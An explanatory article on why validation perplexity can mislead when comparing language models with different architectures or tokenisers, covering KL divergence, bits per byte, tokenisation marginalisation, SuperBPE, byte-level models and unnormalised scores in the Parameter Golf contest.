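# Why validation perplexity can mislead when language model architectures differ

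## How perplexity is computed and what a lower score shows

Perplexity measures how well a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of writing, predicts text. Researchers hold back part of a large collection of text as validation text, train the model on the rest, and then check how much probability it gives to the validation text. Lower perplexity means that the model gave that text a higher probability.

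Perplexity takes little compute, needs no human judges and comes from the same calculation used in training. It has therefore become the usual way to choose between architectures, the network designs that set how many layers a model has, how it looks back at earlier words and what it keeps in memory. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) note in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that it is increasingly used both as a training loss and as a quick measure of quality, and argue that it may be unsuitable for choosing between models. A new architecture can improve the score without changing the model's writing or its performance on tasks, and sometimes those improve while the score stays the same.

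### From probabilities to a score

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model reads the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. That list is the model's output distribution for the next position. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur, each given the ones before it, gives the probability of the whole text:

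$$q(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Take a text of four tokens, "The dog barked loudly", and a model with these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| dog | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| barked | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| loudly | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The product is 0.001, so the model gives this text one chance in a thousand. The logarithms sum to about 6.91, and dividing by four gives 1.727. This average is the cross-entropy, or validation loss, here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Perplexity is its exponential:

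$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}=\exp(\mathcal{L})$$

For the four tokens, the perplexity is $e^{1.727}$, or 5.62. In base 2, the loss is 2.49 bits per token and the perplexity is the same.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives an equivalent form, the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities, which here is the fourth root of 1,000. This form makes the scale easier to read. A model that gave 0.25 to every correct token would have a perplexity of 4, one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 50,000, and a perfect predictor would have 1. People sometimes describe perplexity as the "effective number of choices", which is fine as an intuition, but readers can infer little from it about how often the model's best guess is right. In 1992, the lowest published perplexity for the Brown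 Corpus, a million words of American English, was about 247 per word, yet always guessing "the" would be right about 7 percent of the time, far more often than one time in 247.

The logarithm also makes the average sensitive to any single token that the model gave a very low probability. If the model above had given "loudly" 0.01 instead of 0.25, with the other three tokens unchanged, its perplexity would have risen from 5.62 to 12.6. If a model gives zero probability to a token that occurs, its perplexity is infinite.

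### Why lower means closer, and closer in which sense

Call the source of the text $P$: the imagined distribution from which people's writing comes. Call the model $Q$. With enough validation text, the measured loss approaches the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts once one adds and subtracts the same term:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \;+\; \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

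The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. The second term is the KL divergence from the source to the model, KL(P‖Q), which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The entropy of the source does not depend on the model, so it cancels when two models' losses are compared on the same text in the same units. The difference between the losses then estimates the difference between the models' divergences from the source. The model with the lower loss fits the source more closely, whatever its architecture. The comparison does not show how far the better model is from perfect, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing.

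"Closely" has a particular meaning here because KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(P‖Q) averages over what people write, while KL(Q‖P) averages over what the model writes. Suppose people finish "She poured the tea into the" with "cup" 49.5 percent of the time, "mug" 49.5 percent of the time, and "moon" 1 percent of the time. One model spreads its probability widely, with half of it on "moon". Another puts nearly all of its probability on "cup".

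| | cup | mug | moon | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Wide model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 3.97 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 10.34 |

The wide model has much lower perplexity than the narrow model, even though it writes nonsense half the time. The narrow model almost never writes nonsense, but its perplexity is higher because it gives "mug" a probability of 1%, and people write "mug" half the time. The ranking reverses if we instead score the text each model writes by how likely people are to write it.

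Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, used this asymmetry to explain why models trained for likelihood produce odd samples. When a model is too simple to match the source, minimising KL(P‖Q) makes it cover everything people write, but also assign probability to text that should have none. Minimising KL(Q‖P) instead concentrates the model's probability on the most common kinds of writing and leaves out the rest. Huszár argued that this second direction is closer to what a human judge of samples cares about, assuming that a judge dislikes whatever is improbable under real writing. It is impractical as a training objective because it requires the probability of the model's output under $P$, and researchers have only samples from $P$. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, describe the same property of the likelihood loss more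 favourably, calling the loss a coverage metric.

A model can have a low perplexity even if most of the text it generates is nonsense. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme example for image models, and the same arithmetic applies to text. If a mixture draws each text from a good model 1 percent of the time and from pure noise the other 99 percent, it still gives every text at least a hundredth of the good model's probability. Its total loss on a whole text is therefore at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds at most 0.0046 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 10 to no more than 10.05.

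The mixture in this example can still be a good tool. Theis and colleagues show that once the model has real data to condition on, nearly all the weight moves to the good component, so it would still classify well. By the same reasoning, it would continue a long, sensible prompt well, although its unprompted output would be rubbish. They also give the opposite case, a lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added, which produces convincing pictures but assigns very low likelihood to new ones.

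### Scored on real text, used on its own

To compute perplexity, an evaluator scores the model's predictions of each token in an existing text, so the model doesn't generate any text itself. When the evaluator scores "barked", the model is given "The dog", even if it would have started with "My cat" on its own. But during generation, the program picks a token from the output distribution, appends it, and feeds the result back in as input. According to Huszár, the text so far can then become unlike anything in the training data, and the model has trouble recovering and drifts into near-random output.

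*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured this drift by tracking the entropy of the model's distribution (how spread out its next-word probabilities are) during generation. The entropy would hold steady in a well-matched model, but it rose with each step away from the real text in both models tested, an older recurrent network and the GPT-2 Transformer. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) examined 5,000 generated passages of up to 200 tokens each. Text sampled directly from the model's distribution had higher perplexity than human text under the same model. Other ways of picking tokens could lower the perplexity below the human level, but the resulting text tended to lack variety and fall into repetition loops.

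In theory, a lower loss may not fix this. Under a bound that Cao and colleagues restate, even a small KL divergence allows the entropy to move away from the loss by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) concludes that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy may give little control over what the model generates.

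Worst cases are not always typical, so measurements matter more. Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. From the start of a real text to its end, the loss stayed flat or fell slightly. Over the course of text the models generated themselves, the entropy rose, and on the two prose datasets it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. The gap between entropy and loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. They calculate that at an exponent of −0.10, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

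All four model families in the study are Transformers, so it cannot show that one architecture drifts more than another. It does show that larger models are barely more stable when generating prose, even though they are better overall. Two architectures with equal validation loss could differ considerably in how they recover from a bad token, and testing them only on real text would not reveal the difference.

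### What a fair comparison needs

The derivation above is valid only if both models are evaluated on the same text and their scores are in the same units. The probabilities must also be exact and sum to one over all possible tokens, and neither model can have access to the token it is predicting.

The first two conditions are often not met. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) distinguishes three cases. Perplexities are comparable when two models share a tokeniser and a test set. When models tokenise the same text differently, their scores are comparable after rescaling to a shared unit such as characters. Scores on different languages are not comparable, even when the test sets are translations of the same text, because the source distribution differs.

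Comparing perplexities on the same text also requires letting each model look back at the same amount of it. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that a GPT-2 model scores 19.44 on a standard Wikipedia test set when the evaluator cuts the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. When the blocks overlap so that most predictions have at least 512 tokens of context, the same model scores 16.44 on the same text. That 15 percent drop is larger than many architectural improvements achieve. As Sebastian Raschka points out, the evaluator also has to use the model's original probabilities, without the temperature changes or removal of unlikely tokens that are common when generating text.

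Many architectural changes leave perplexity scores comparable. A Transformer with more layers, or with a different attention mechanism that still reads only earlier tokens, gives exact next-token probabilities over the same vocabulary. A model that reads raw bytes or uses a new tokeniser changes the unit of prediction, so researchers convert the scores to bits per byte. A recurrent model with no fixed window makes it harder to compare models with equal context. A masked model such as BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides, so it has no chain of next-token probabilities, and Hugging Face warns that perplexity is not well defined for it. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps, usually give only a bound on the likelihood. If a system mixes in a second distribution from a searchable store, the combined probabilities must still sum to one, and the store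 must not contain the validation text. Any component that lets later tokens influence earlier predictions makes the score invalid and misleadingly low.

### The early record

Jelinek et al. proposed perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks, because vocabulary size was a poor guide. In their comparison, a task with a 1,011-word vocabulary had a perplexity of 6.41 per word, while a task with only 250 words had a perplexity of 7.74. They acknowledged at the time that the measure had weaknesses.

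Speech researchers then used perplexity to rank the language models in their recognisers, where they could check it against word error rate, roughly the share of words the recogniser gets wrong. The two sometimes agreed well. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a post on a linguistics blog, compares each language model's entropy in bits (the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity) with the resulting word error rate. When the error rate $w$ is rewritten as $\log(w/(1-w))$, the relationship is close to a straight line. The post's author expects that a different acoustic model, the part of the recogniser that handles the sound, would change the error rates somewhat but not the overall relationship.

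Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf described an early version of the architecture problem in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (1999). They wrote that perplexity tracks word error well among simple n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, but poorly when the comparison includes more complicated language models. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld had raised similar doubts in 1998.

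*Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) offers a probable reason why lower perplexity doesn't always mean more accurate speech recognition. Perplexity depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct text, while a recogniser has to choose between the correct text and alternatives that fit the audio. Suppose the speaker said "two" and the audio fits "too" equally well. A model that assigns 0.05 to "two" and 0.06 to "too" has better perplexity at that position than one that assigns them 0.02 and 0.001, but it leads the recogniser to choose the wrong word.

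The strongest early result in perplexity's favour came from Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Human raters marked each reply as sensible or not and as specific or not, and a model's rating was the average of the two percentages. The team trained many versions, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the length of training, and whether the network was an ordinary Transformer or a variant called the Evolved Transformer. Although the versions differed in architecture, perplexity ranked them almost as the raters did, accounting for 93 percent of the variation in ratings from open conversation ($R^2 = 0.93$) and 94 percent on a fixed set of prompts.

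But every version was a Transformer of some sort, trained on the same conversations with the same vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, and the team always generated replies by sampling 20 candidates and keeping the most probable. The conditions for a fair comparison held about as well as they ever do. In 2015, Theis and colleagues had warned that a similar correlation for images might vanish with a different set of models.

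The Meena paper also gives evidence that perplexity doesn't capture everything that affects a model's rating. The best model had a perplexity of 10.2 and a rating of 72 percent. Adiwardana and colleagues raised the rating to 74 percent by changing only the sampling settings, then to 79 percent by adding a rule that rejected candidate responses repeating earlier turns. Human conversation scored 86 percent, so these two changes closed half the gap to human level without altering the network or its perplexity.

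Facebook replied three months later with *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), which stated that two models with the same perplexity can give vastly different results under different decoding algorithms, the procedures that turn probabilities into text. Setting a minimum reply length greatly changed how raters judged the replies. Raters found Facebook's best model more engaging than Meena by 75 percent to 25. That margin can't be attributed to decoding alone, because the Facebook team had also fine-tuned on conversations chosen to show personality, knowledge and empathy.

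## Why perplexities from different tokenisers cannot be compared

Perplexity is an average over tokens, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser. A tokeniser that cuts text finely spreads the total loss over more tokens, which lowers the average even if the model predicts the text no better.

Take a text of 1,000 bytes, the units in which computers store characters (one byte for an English letter, three for most Chinese characters). Two invented models score it:

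| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 2.00 nats | 500 nats | 7.4 | 0.721 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.45 nats | 490 nats | 11.6 | 0.707 |

B's total loss is 10 nats lower than A's, so B gives the text about 22,000 times as much probability ($e^{10}$). A still has a far lower perplexity because its tokens are four bytes long on average and B's are five. A longer token is usually harder to predict because it contains more of the text.

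### Converting to bits per byte

The total loss covers the same text however many pieces it comes in, so that is the quantity to compare. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model, and convert nats to bits:

$$\mathrm{BPB}=\frac{N_{\text{tokens}}\cdot\mathcal{L}}{N_{\text{bytes}}\cdot\ln 2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss per token in nats. For model A this gives 250 × 2.0 / (1,000 × 0.693), or 0.721. The result also measures compression, since a program that used B's probabilities could store this text in about 707 bits instead of 8,000.

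Anyone who prefers perplexities can convert them all to one tokeniser's units. Taylor and McCoy, in a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, do this by raising model B's perplexity to the power $n_B/n_A$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the two models' token counts. In the example, $11.6^{200/250}$ is 7.1, just below A's 7.4.

They applied the correction to 18 openly available models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokeniser as the reference. Mixtral's tokeniser produced 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama 3's. Mixtral 8x7B had a lower raw perplexity than Gemma 3 27B (4.10 against 4.74), but a slightly higher one after the correction (4.99 against 4.90). Qwen 2.5 1.5B also lost its lead over Llama 3.2 1B.

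Both conversions assume that the tokens preserve the whole text. Some older tokenisers replace rare words with a single "unknown" marker, which makes the text easier to predict, and changing the unit doesn't correct for that. The conversions also don't equalise context. A window of a fixed number of tokens holds about 12 percent less text with Mixtral's tokeniser than with Llama 3's, so the model has less context for each prediction.

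### One text, many cuts

The total loss measures the probability of one particular sequence of tokens, and most texts correspond to many. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of the string "cab". A vocabulary that contains "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab" allows four cuts: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. The tokeniser normally produces the same one every time, the canonical cut, and most models train on nothing else. But a model still gives the other cuts some probability, and occasionally generates one. The probability of the text is the sum over all of them:

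$$q(\text{text})=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{cuts}} q(t)\;\geq\; q(t_{\text{canonical}})$$

Scoring the canonical cut alone therefore gives a lower limit on the text's probability and an upper limit on its bits per byte.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that researchers should report a text's probability summed over all its possible tokenisations, because the usual score, which uses only one, partly measures how well the tokeniser split the text. Computing the full sum is infeasible for all but very short texts. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted more than $10^{267}$ ways to split their own abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. They also proved that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no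 known fast solution.

Cao and Rimell estimated it by importance sampling. They drew 128 cuts of each document from an easier distribution $Q$, in this case the tokeniser's own, and averaged the model's probability for each cut divided by its probability under $Q$:

$$q(\text{text})\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{q(t_k)}{Q(t_k\mid \text{text})}$$

They also tried variants that never sample the same tokenisation twice or always include the canonical one. For a Transformer trained on English news, the best estimates lowered perplexity per word from 22.62 to 22.56 on new articles from the same source, and from 179.2 to 175.9 on scientific abstracts. The second drop is 1.9 percent of the perplexity but about 0.4 percent of the loss, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Chirkova and colleagues reported their results as a share of the loss, so the table below puts both studies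 on that scale.

| Study | Model and text | Reduction in loss from summing |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Rimell | News model, news | 0.1% |
| Cao and Rimell | News model, scientific abstracts | 0.4% |
| Chirkova and colleagues | GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% |
| Chirkova and colleagues | GPT-2, tweets | 1.6% |
| Chirkova and colleagues | GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 2.0% |
| Chirkova and colleagues | BLOOM, French | 0.1% |
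| Chirkova and colleagues | BLOOM, Basque | 1.3% |

The correction is small because models depend heavily on words being split in a familiar way. Cao and Rimell measured the loss on words that occur more than once in a document. In the held-out news, the average loss on a word was 4.19 at its first appearance and 2.59 when it recurred, split into the same pieces. When it recurred split into different pieces, the loss was 16.69, about four times the loss at its first appearance.

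Rare words can be exceptions. For "tongueless", Geh and colleagues found that the model Gemma gave the canonical cut 47 percent of the word's probability and "tongue/less" 52 percent. For the string "Hypnopaturist", the canonical cut had 0.04 percent, so scoring only that cut overstates the loss on the word by about 11 bits.

The published corrections may be somewhat too low. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) tested the sampling method that Geh and colleagues had used. They compared its estimates of the total probability of the non-canonical cuts with a guaranteed lower limit, calculated by adding up the probabilities of distinct cuts. The sampled estimate fell below that limit in 52 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They still found that the canonical cut holds most of the probability.

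*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the leak by forbidding every non-canonical cut. If a model puts a share $Z$ of its probability on canonical sequences, removing the rest and rescaling lowers the loss on every text by exactly $-\log Z$. For the smallest GPT-2, the reduction was 1.9 bits on texts with an average loss of 201 bits, and across all the models and datasets tested the improvement was never more than about 1 percent. By the same formula, a reduction of 1.9 bits implies that only about 27 percent of the texts this model generates would be canonical from start to finish. A leak that affects most long generated texts can therefore have little effect on the score.

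*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect, with a significant improvement in bits per byte from scoring text as characters. That result is hard to reconcile with the table, or with *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), where a 1-billion-parameter model converted to predict characters nearly matched its original bits per character on 100,000 documents.

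For most comparisons on ordinary prose, scoring only the canonical tokenisation is good enough. But models A and B at the start of this section differ by only 2 percent in bits per byte, and on speech transcripts, including the other tokenisations could improve one model's score by that much without changing the other's. The risk is greater if one model was trained on randomly varied tokenisations, as some are to handle unusual spellings better. Such a model should put more probability on non-canonical tokenisations, and a score based on a single tokenisation leaves that probability out, which makes the model look worse than it is.

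### SuperBPE: slightly worse bits per byte, better task scores

Bits per byte can still rank two models differently from their task results. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the models' designs differed only in the tokeniser. Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, but usually not across spaces. SuperBPE builds most of its vocabulary the same way, then allows merges across spaces, so that common phrases become single tokens. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with BPE and 7 with SuperBPE.

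Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on English text, all with the same vocabulary size (200,000), training compute and context length in bytes. In the best SuperBPE model, the first 180,000 tokens in the vocabulary came from ordinary BPE. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter SuperBPE model that uses as much inference compute per byte as the 8-billion-parameter BPE model.

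| | BPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 8B | SuperBPE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.46 | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| Training steps | 76,543 | 107,982 | 77,525 |
| Bits per byte | 0.7465 | 0.7482 | 0.7445 |
| Average score on 30 tasks | 39.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |

The two 8-billion-parameter models would have perplexities per token of about 10 and 24, almost entirely because their tokens differ in length. Their bits per byte are within 0.2 percent of each other, with SuperBPE slightly worse. That difference is smaller than most of the corrections in the earlier table. SuperBPE's vocabulary also allows more ways to cut the same text into tokens, such as "by the way" as one token or three, so summing the probabilities of all the possible cuts might reverse the order.

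The 8-billion-parameter SuperBPE model beat the baseline on 25 of 30 tasks. It scored 44.7 percent against 36.5 on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and 67.1 against 46.6 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its only statistically significant loss was on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story and is the task most like ordinary language modelling. It scored 70.6 there against the baseline's 77.0, having led for most of training before dropping near the end.

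SuperBPE's average gain was 9.7 points on multiple-choice tasks, but the published scores for the other 18 tasks give an average gain of about 0.3. The BPE model scored not far above chance on several of the multiple-choice tests (29.7 percent on HellaSwag, which has four options), so SuperBPE may have helped partly by letting the model handle the question format sooner.

To explain the mismatch, Liu and colleagues plotted a histogram of the loss on each token. The SuperBPE model had fewer tokens with very low loss and fewer with very high loss. They attribute the shortage of low-loss tokens to a few very common words, such as "the", "of" and "to", which are easy to predict. These words appear as separate tokens about ten times as often under BPE as under SuperBPE, which absorbs them into phrases. They argue that having fewer high-loss tokens means SuperBPE does better on the hardest tokens,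 which task scores tend to depend on.

They tested this by leaving out the three common words, and SuperBPE then did better by 0.02 bits per byte. This supports the claim that easy words pull down BPE's average, but the comparison isn't fair. Leaving out "the" as a token removes nearly every "the" from the BPE model's score, while the SuperBPE model's score still includes the many that sit inside multi-word tokens, so the two models are no longer scored on the same text.

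The histogram has a similar problem because Liu and colleagues divided each token's loss by the tokeniser's average token length. A 20-bit loss on one token therefore appears as 4.5 bits per byte for BPE and 3.3 for SuperBPE, which accounts for some of the thinner tail. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a comparison between a model that predicts bytes and one that predicts ordinary tokens. The byte model's losses were much more spread out. Averaging them over the stretches of text covered by the other model's tokens removed most of the difference, because larger units smooth out the losses even when the predictions are the same.

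The link to tasks remains a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues did not show that the tokens that decide their 30 tasks are the ones on which SuperBPE has the advantage. A simpler possible cause is extra training text. At equal compute, the 8-billion-parameter SuperBPE model trained for 41 percent more steps than the BPE model, and so on about 41 percent more text. Extra text can't fully explain the task results, because the 11-billion-parameter SuperBPE model trained on about as much text as the BPE model and had the same task average as the smaller SuperBPE model. But it also had more parameters, and no two finished models in the comparison match in both size and amount of training text.

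In smaller runs, the ranking by bits per byte also changed with training length. SuperBPE models with as many parameters as their BPE counterparts scored better after short training and worse after long training. Larger SuperBPE models that took the same compute to run as the BPE models scored better throughout. Further tests should now be faster, because *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) cut the time to build such a tokeniser from one gigabyte of text to about ten minutes on one processor. A similar method had needed 4.7 days.

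### Models that learn their own segmentation

Several architectures published since 2024 do without a fixed tokeniser. Wang and colleagues list BLT, H-Net and ByteFlow. In BLT, the first layers read bytes and group them into chunks of varying length, a larger set of layers processes the chunks, and the last layers turn them back into bytes. BLT uses a small separate byte model to decide where the chunks begin, while H-Net learns the boundaries together with the rest of the network.

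The chunks save computation, but they are internal to the model. Its output is still a probability for each of the 256 possible bytes, one position after another, so a text has only one cut and the product of the probabilities is exact, provided that the chunk boundaries never depend on bytes still to come. Bits per byte is then simply the model's loss in base 2. When a token model is scored on its canonical cut, the comparison leans slightly towards the byte model, by the amount that summing over cuts would have recovered. (A byte score for a token model also needs a correct way of spreading its probabilities over bytes if anyone wants it position by position, but the total for a whole text does not.)

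Deciding what the two models should have in common is harder. A typical token covers about four bytes, so a plain byte model takes about four times as many steps through the same text and does far more computation than a token model with the same number of parameters. Wang and colleagues trained byte models without any built-in chunking, and token models with a vocabulary of 49,152, at a range of sizes and compute budgets. The best byte models had lower bits per byte than token models with the same number of parameters, but the token models had lower bits per byte at every budget when training compute was equal.

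The byte models also had two aids that the token models in the main comparison lacked: a way of feeding in short groups of neighbouring bytes, and an early training phase that processed four bytes at a time, which let the model train on more text. Both kinds of model improved with these aids, but the byte models improved more.

Which type of model did better on tasks depended on the skill tested. On CUTE, a test of spelling and letter manipulation, a byte model with 200 million parameters scored 99 percent, while a token model with 3 billion scored 81 percent. Byte models also did better than token models of the same size on 21 standard text tasks. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the extra computation per parameter, and checked by running the token models' layers four times for each token. This closed most of the gap in bits per byte. The modified token models then answered questions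 better than the ordinary byte models at every size tested, although their bits per byte remained slightly higher.

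## Scores that are not valid probabilities

Converting to bits per byte cannot fix a score if the probabilities behind it don't sum to one, or if they depend on the token being predicted. An ordinary Transformer avoids both problems because its final softmax makes the probabilities sum to one and its attention mask hides later tokens. Many newer designs add parts that neither the softmax nor the mask applies to.

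Suppose a model's scores $\tilde q$ add up to $Z$ instead of one. Dividing them all by $Z$ gives a proper distribution $Q$, and the measured loss becomes

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log \tilde q(x) \;=\; H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) - \log Z$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the source. The first two terms are the loss of a valid model, and the third is a discount that has nothing to do with prediction. A total of 2 takes one bit off every token. A program that gave every token a score of 1 would have zero loss on any text.

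A program that reads the next token before scoring it also gets an artificially low perplexity. If it puts all its probability on the token it has just read, each distribution it outputs sums to 1. But every token in the vocabulary would have scored 1 if it had come next, so the scores for the possible next tokens add up to the size of the vocabulary instead of 1.

### A contest scored in bits per byte

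Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026, produced an unusually large public record of both errors. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train a language model, and the model and its code had to fit in 16 megabytes. OpenAI scored the entries in bits per byte on a fixed set of web pages. Entrants submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared code base. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected 2,037 pull requests from 18 March to 30 April and found that a single technique rarely improved the score by more than 1 percent.

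The contest began without full rules on scoring. *Parameter Golf*, a contestant's account by leon2k2k2k, lists four conditions that participants later agreed on. A token's probability may depend only on earlier tokens, the probabilities must sum to one, a model that keeps learning during the test must score a passage before training on it, and each token gets one score. The last condition prevents entrants from scoring the text several times and keeping the best result for each token. If one pass gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, keeping the better score gives 0.9 to whichever token occurs, so the two probabilities sum to 1.8 rather than one.

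### Hashed n-gram caches

An n-gram cache counts which tokens have followed each short run of tokens in the text scored so far. If "the Supreme" has come up ten times and "Court" followed nine times, the cache gives "Court" a probability of 0.9. Blending the cache's distribution with the neural network's is legitimate if both sum to one. Systems that retrieve text from a store do something similar.

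Exact counts for long runs of tokens take a lot of memory, so contestants used hashing. A hash function turns each run into a row number in a table of fixed size, and the program adds one to that row. One table counts contexts, and another counts contexts together with the token that followed. To score a token, the program divides the count for the context and token by the count for the context alone. Different runs sometimes collide, meaning they land on the same row, which then holds the sum of their counts.

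Collisions can only make a count larger. They add to the context's count once, but they also add to the separate row of every candidate token. Let $n$ be the true number of times the context has occurred, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\lambda$ the average number of stray counts in a row. If the strays are spread evenly, the scores of all the candidates add up to

$$Z \approx \frac{n+V\lambda}{n+\lambda}$$

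Suppose a cache has stored 60 million tokens in tables of 4 million rows, so $\lambda$ is 15, and the vocabulary has 1,024 tokens. For a context seen once, every token scores at least 15/16, and the scores sum to about 960 instead of 1. This lowers the measured loss by $\log_2 960$, or about 10 bits per token. A cache full of strays cannot predict the next token, so its loss would be about 10 bits if the scores were normalised, and the excess cancels nearly all of it. The excess is easy to miss because the program computes the score only for the token that occurred.

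The problem is smaller for common contexts. When $n$ is 1,000, the total is about 16, which is worth 4 bits. But most long contexts are rare, and stray counts filling the row of a context that has never occurred can make it look as if it has.

Pull request 972, which Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, submitted on 27 March, tried to fix this. The previous version had claimed 0.2722 bits per byte. The new one looked up counts for all 1,024 tokens, and Idan3011 presented its higher score of 0.3922 as fully normalised. However, the code still divided by the context's count. AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, which is pull request 978, replaced that denominator with the sum of the counts actually looked up:

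$$\text{before: } \frac{n_{c,x}+\beta\, q(x)}{n_c+\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{n_{c,x}+\beta\, q(x)}{\sum_v n_{c,v}+\beta}$$

Here $n_{c,x}$ is the count for token $x$ after context $c$, $n_c$ is the context's count, $q(x)$ is the neural network's probability, and $\beta$ is the weight on the network, set to 2. The two formulas agree only when there are no collisions. Judging from its logs, the rerun averaged about 2.44 bytes per token, and this figure can be used to convert the scores to bits per token and to the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens.

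| | Bits per byte | Bits per token | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.1474 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| With cache, as claimed | 0.3922 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| With cache, normalised | 1.5134 | 3.69 | 0.08 |

Both versions took half of the final probability from the network and half from the cache. If the cache had returned 1 for every token, the blend would have given every token at least 0.5, for a loss of at most 1 bit per token, or 0.41 bits per byte. A cache with no information about the text could therefore have matched the claimed score. With the same split, even a useless cache can raise the network's loss by no more than 0.41 bits per byte. The normalised cache raised the loss by 0.37, so the cache was contributing almost nothing. Idan3011 accepted the correction, called the entire gain a collision artifact and closed the entry.

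OpenAI's *Pull requests* list for that day also includes open submissions claiming stranger scores, 0.0881 and 0.00000035. The validation text was about 151 million bytes long, so the lower score would mean that the model plus 53 bits, or about seven bytes, was enough to reproduce all of it.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar left out 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected that validation data had leaked into them. Pull request 972 would also fall below 0.9, but its error was a wrong denominator.

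### Spreading a token's probability over its bytes

In April, several entrants blended their networks with PPM-D, a classical compression method that predicts the next byte from the few before it. PPM-D works well on repetition, such as a long surname that recurs through a document. The networks predicted tokens, so the entrants had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. If the network gave probability $p$ to a token of $n$ bytes, they assigned $p^{1/n}$ to each byte. Multiplying these byte probabilities gives back $p$, so the network's score without PPM-D is unchanged.

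*Legality clarification*, a question to the organisers, suggests that spreading a token's probability over its bytes might satisfy the rules, assuming that the resulting probabilities sum to one over the 256 possible bytes. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, shows that they don't with a small example, and credits the argument to another participant, sharpobject. Two two-byte tokens start with "a" and have probability 0.25 each, and a single-byte token "b" has probability 0.5. Each two-byte token contributes the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5, to the probability of "a". So "a" gets 1.0 and "b" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

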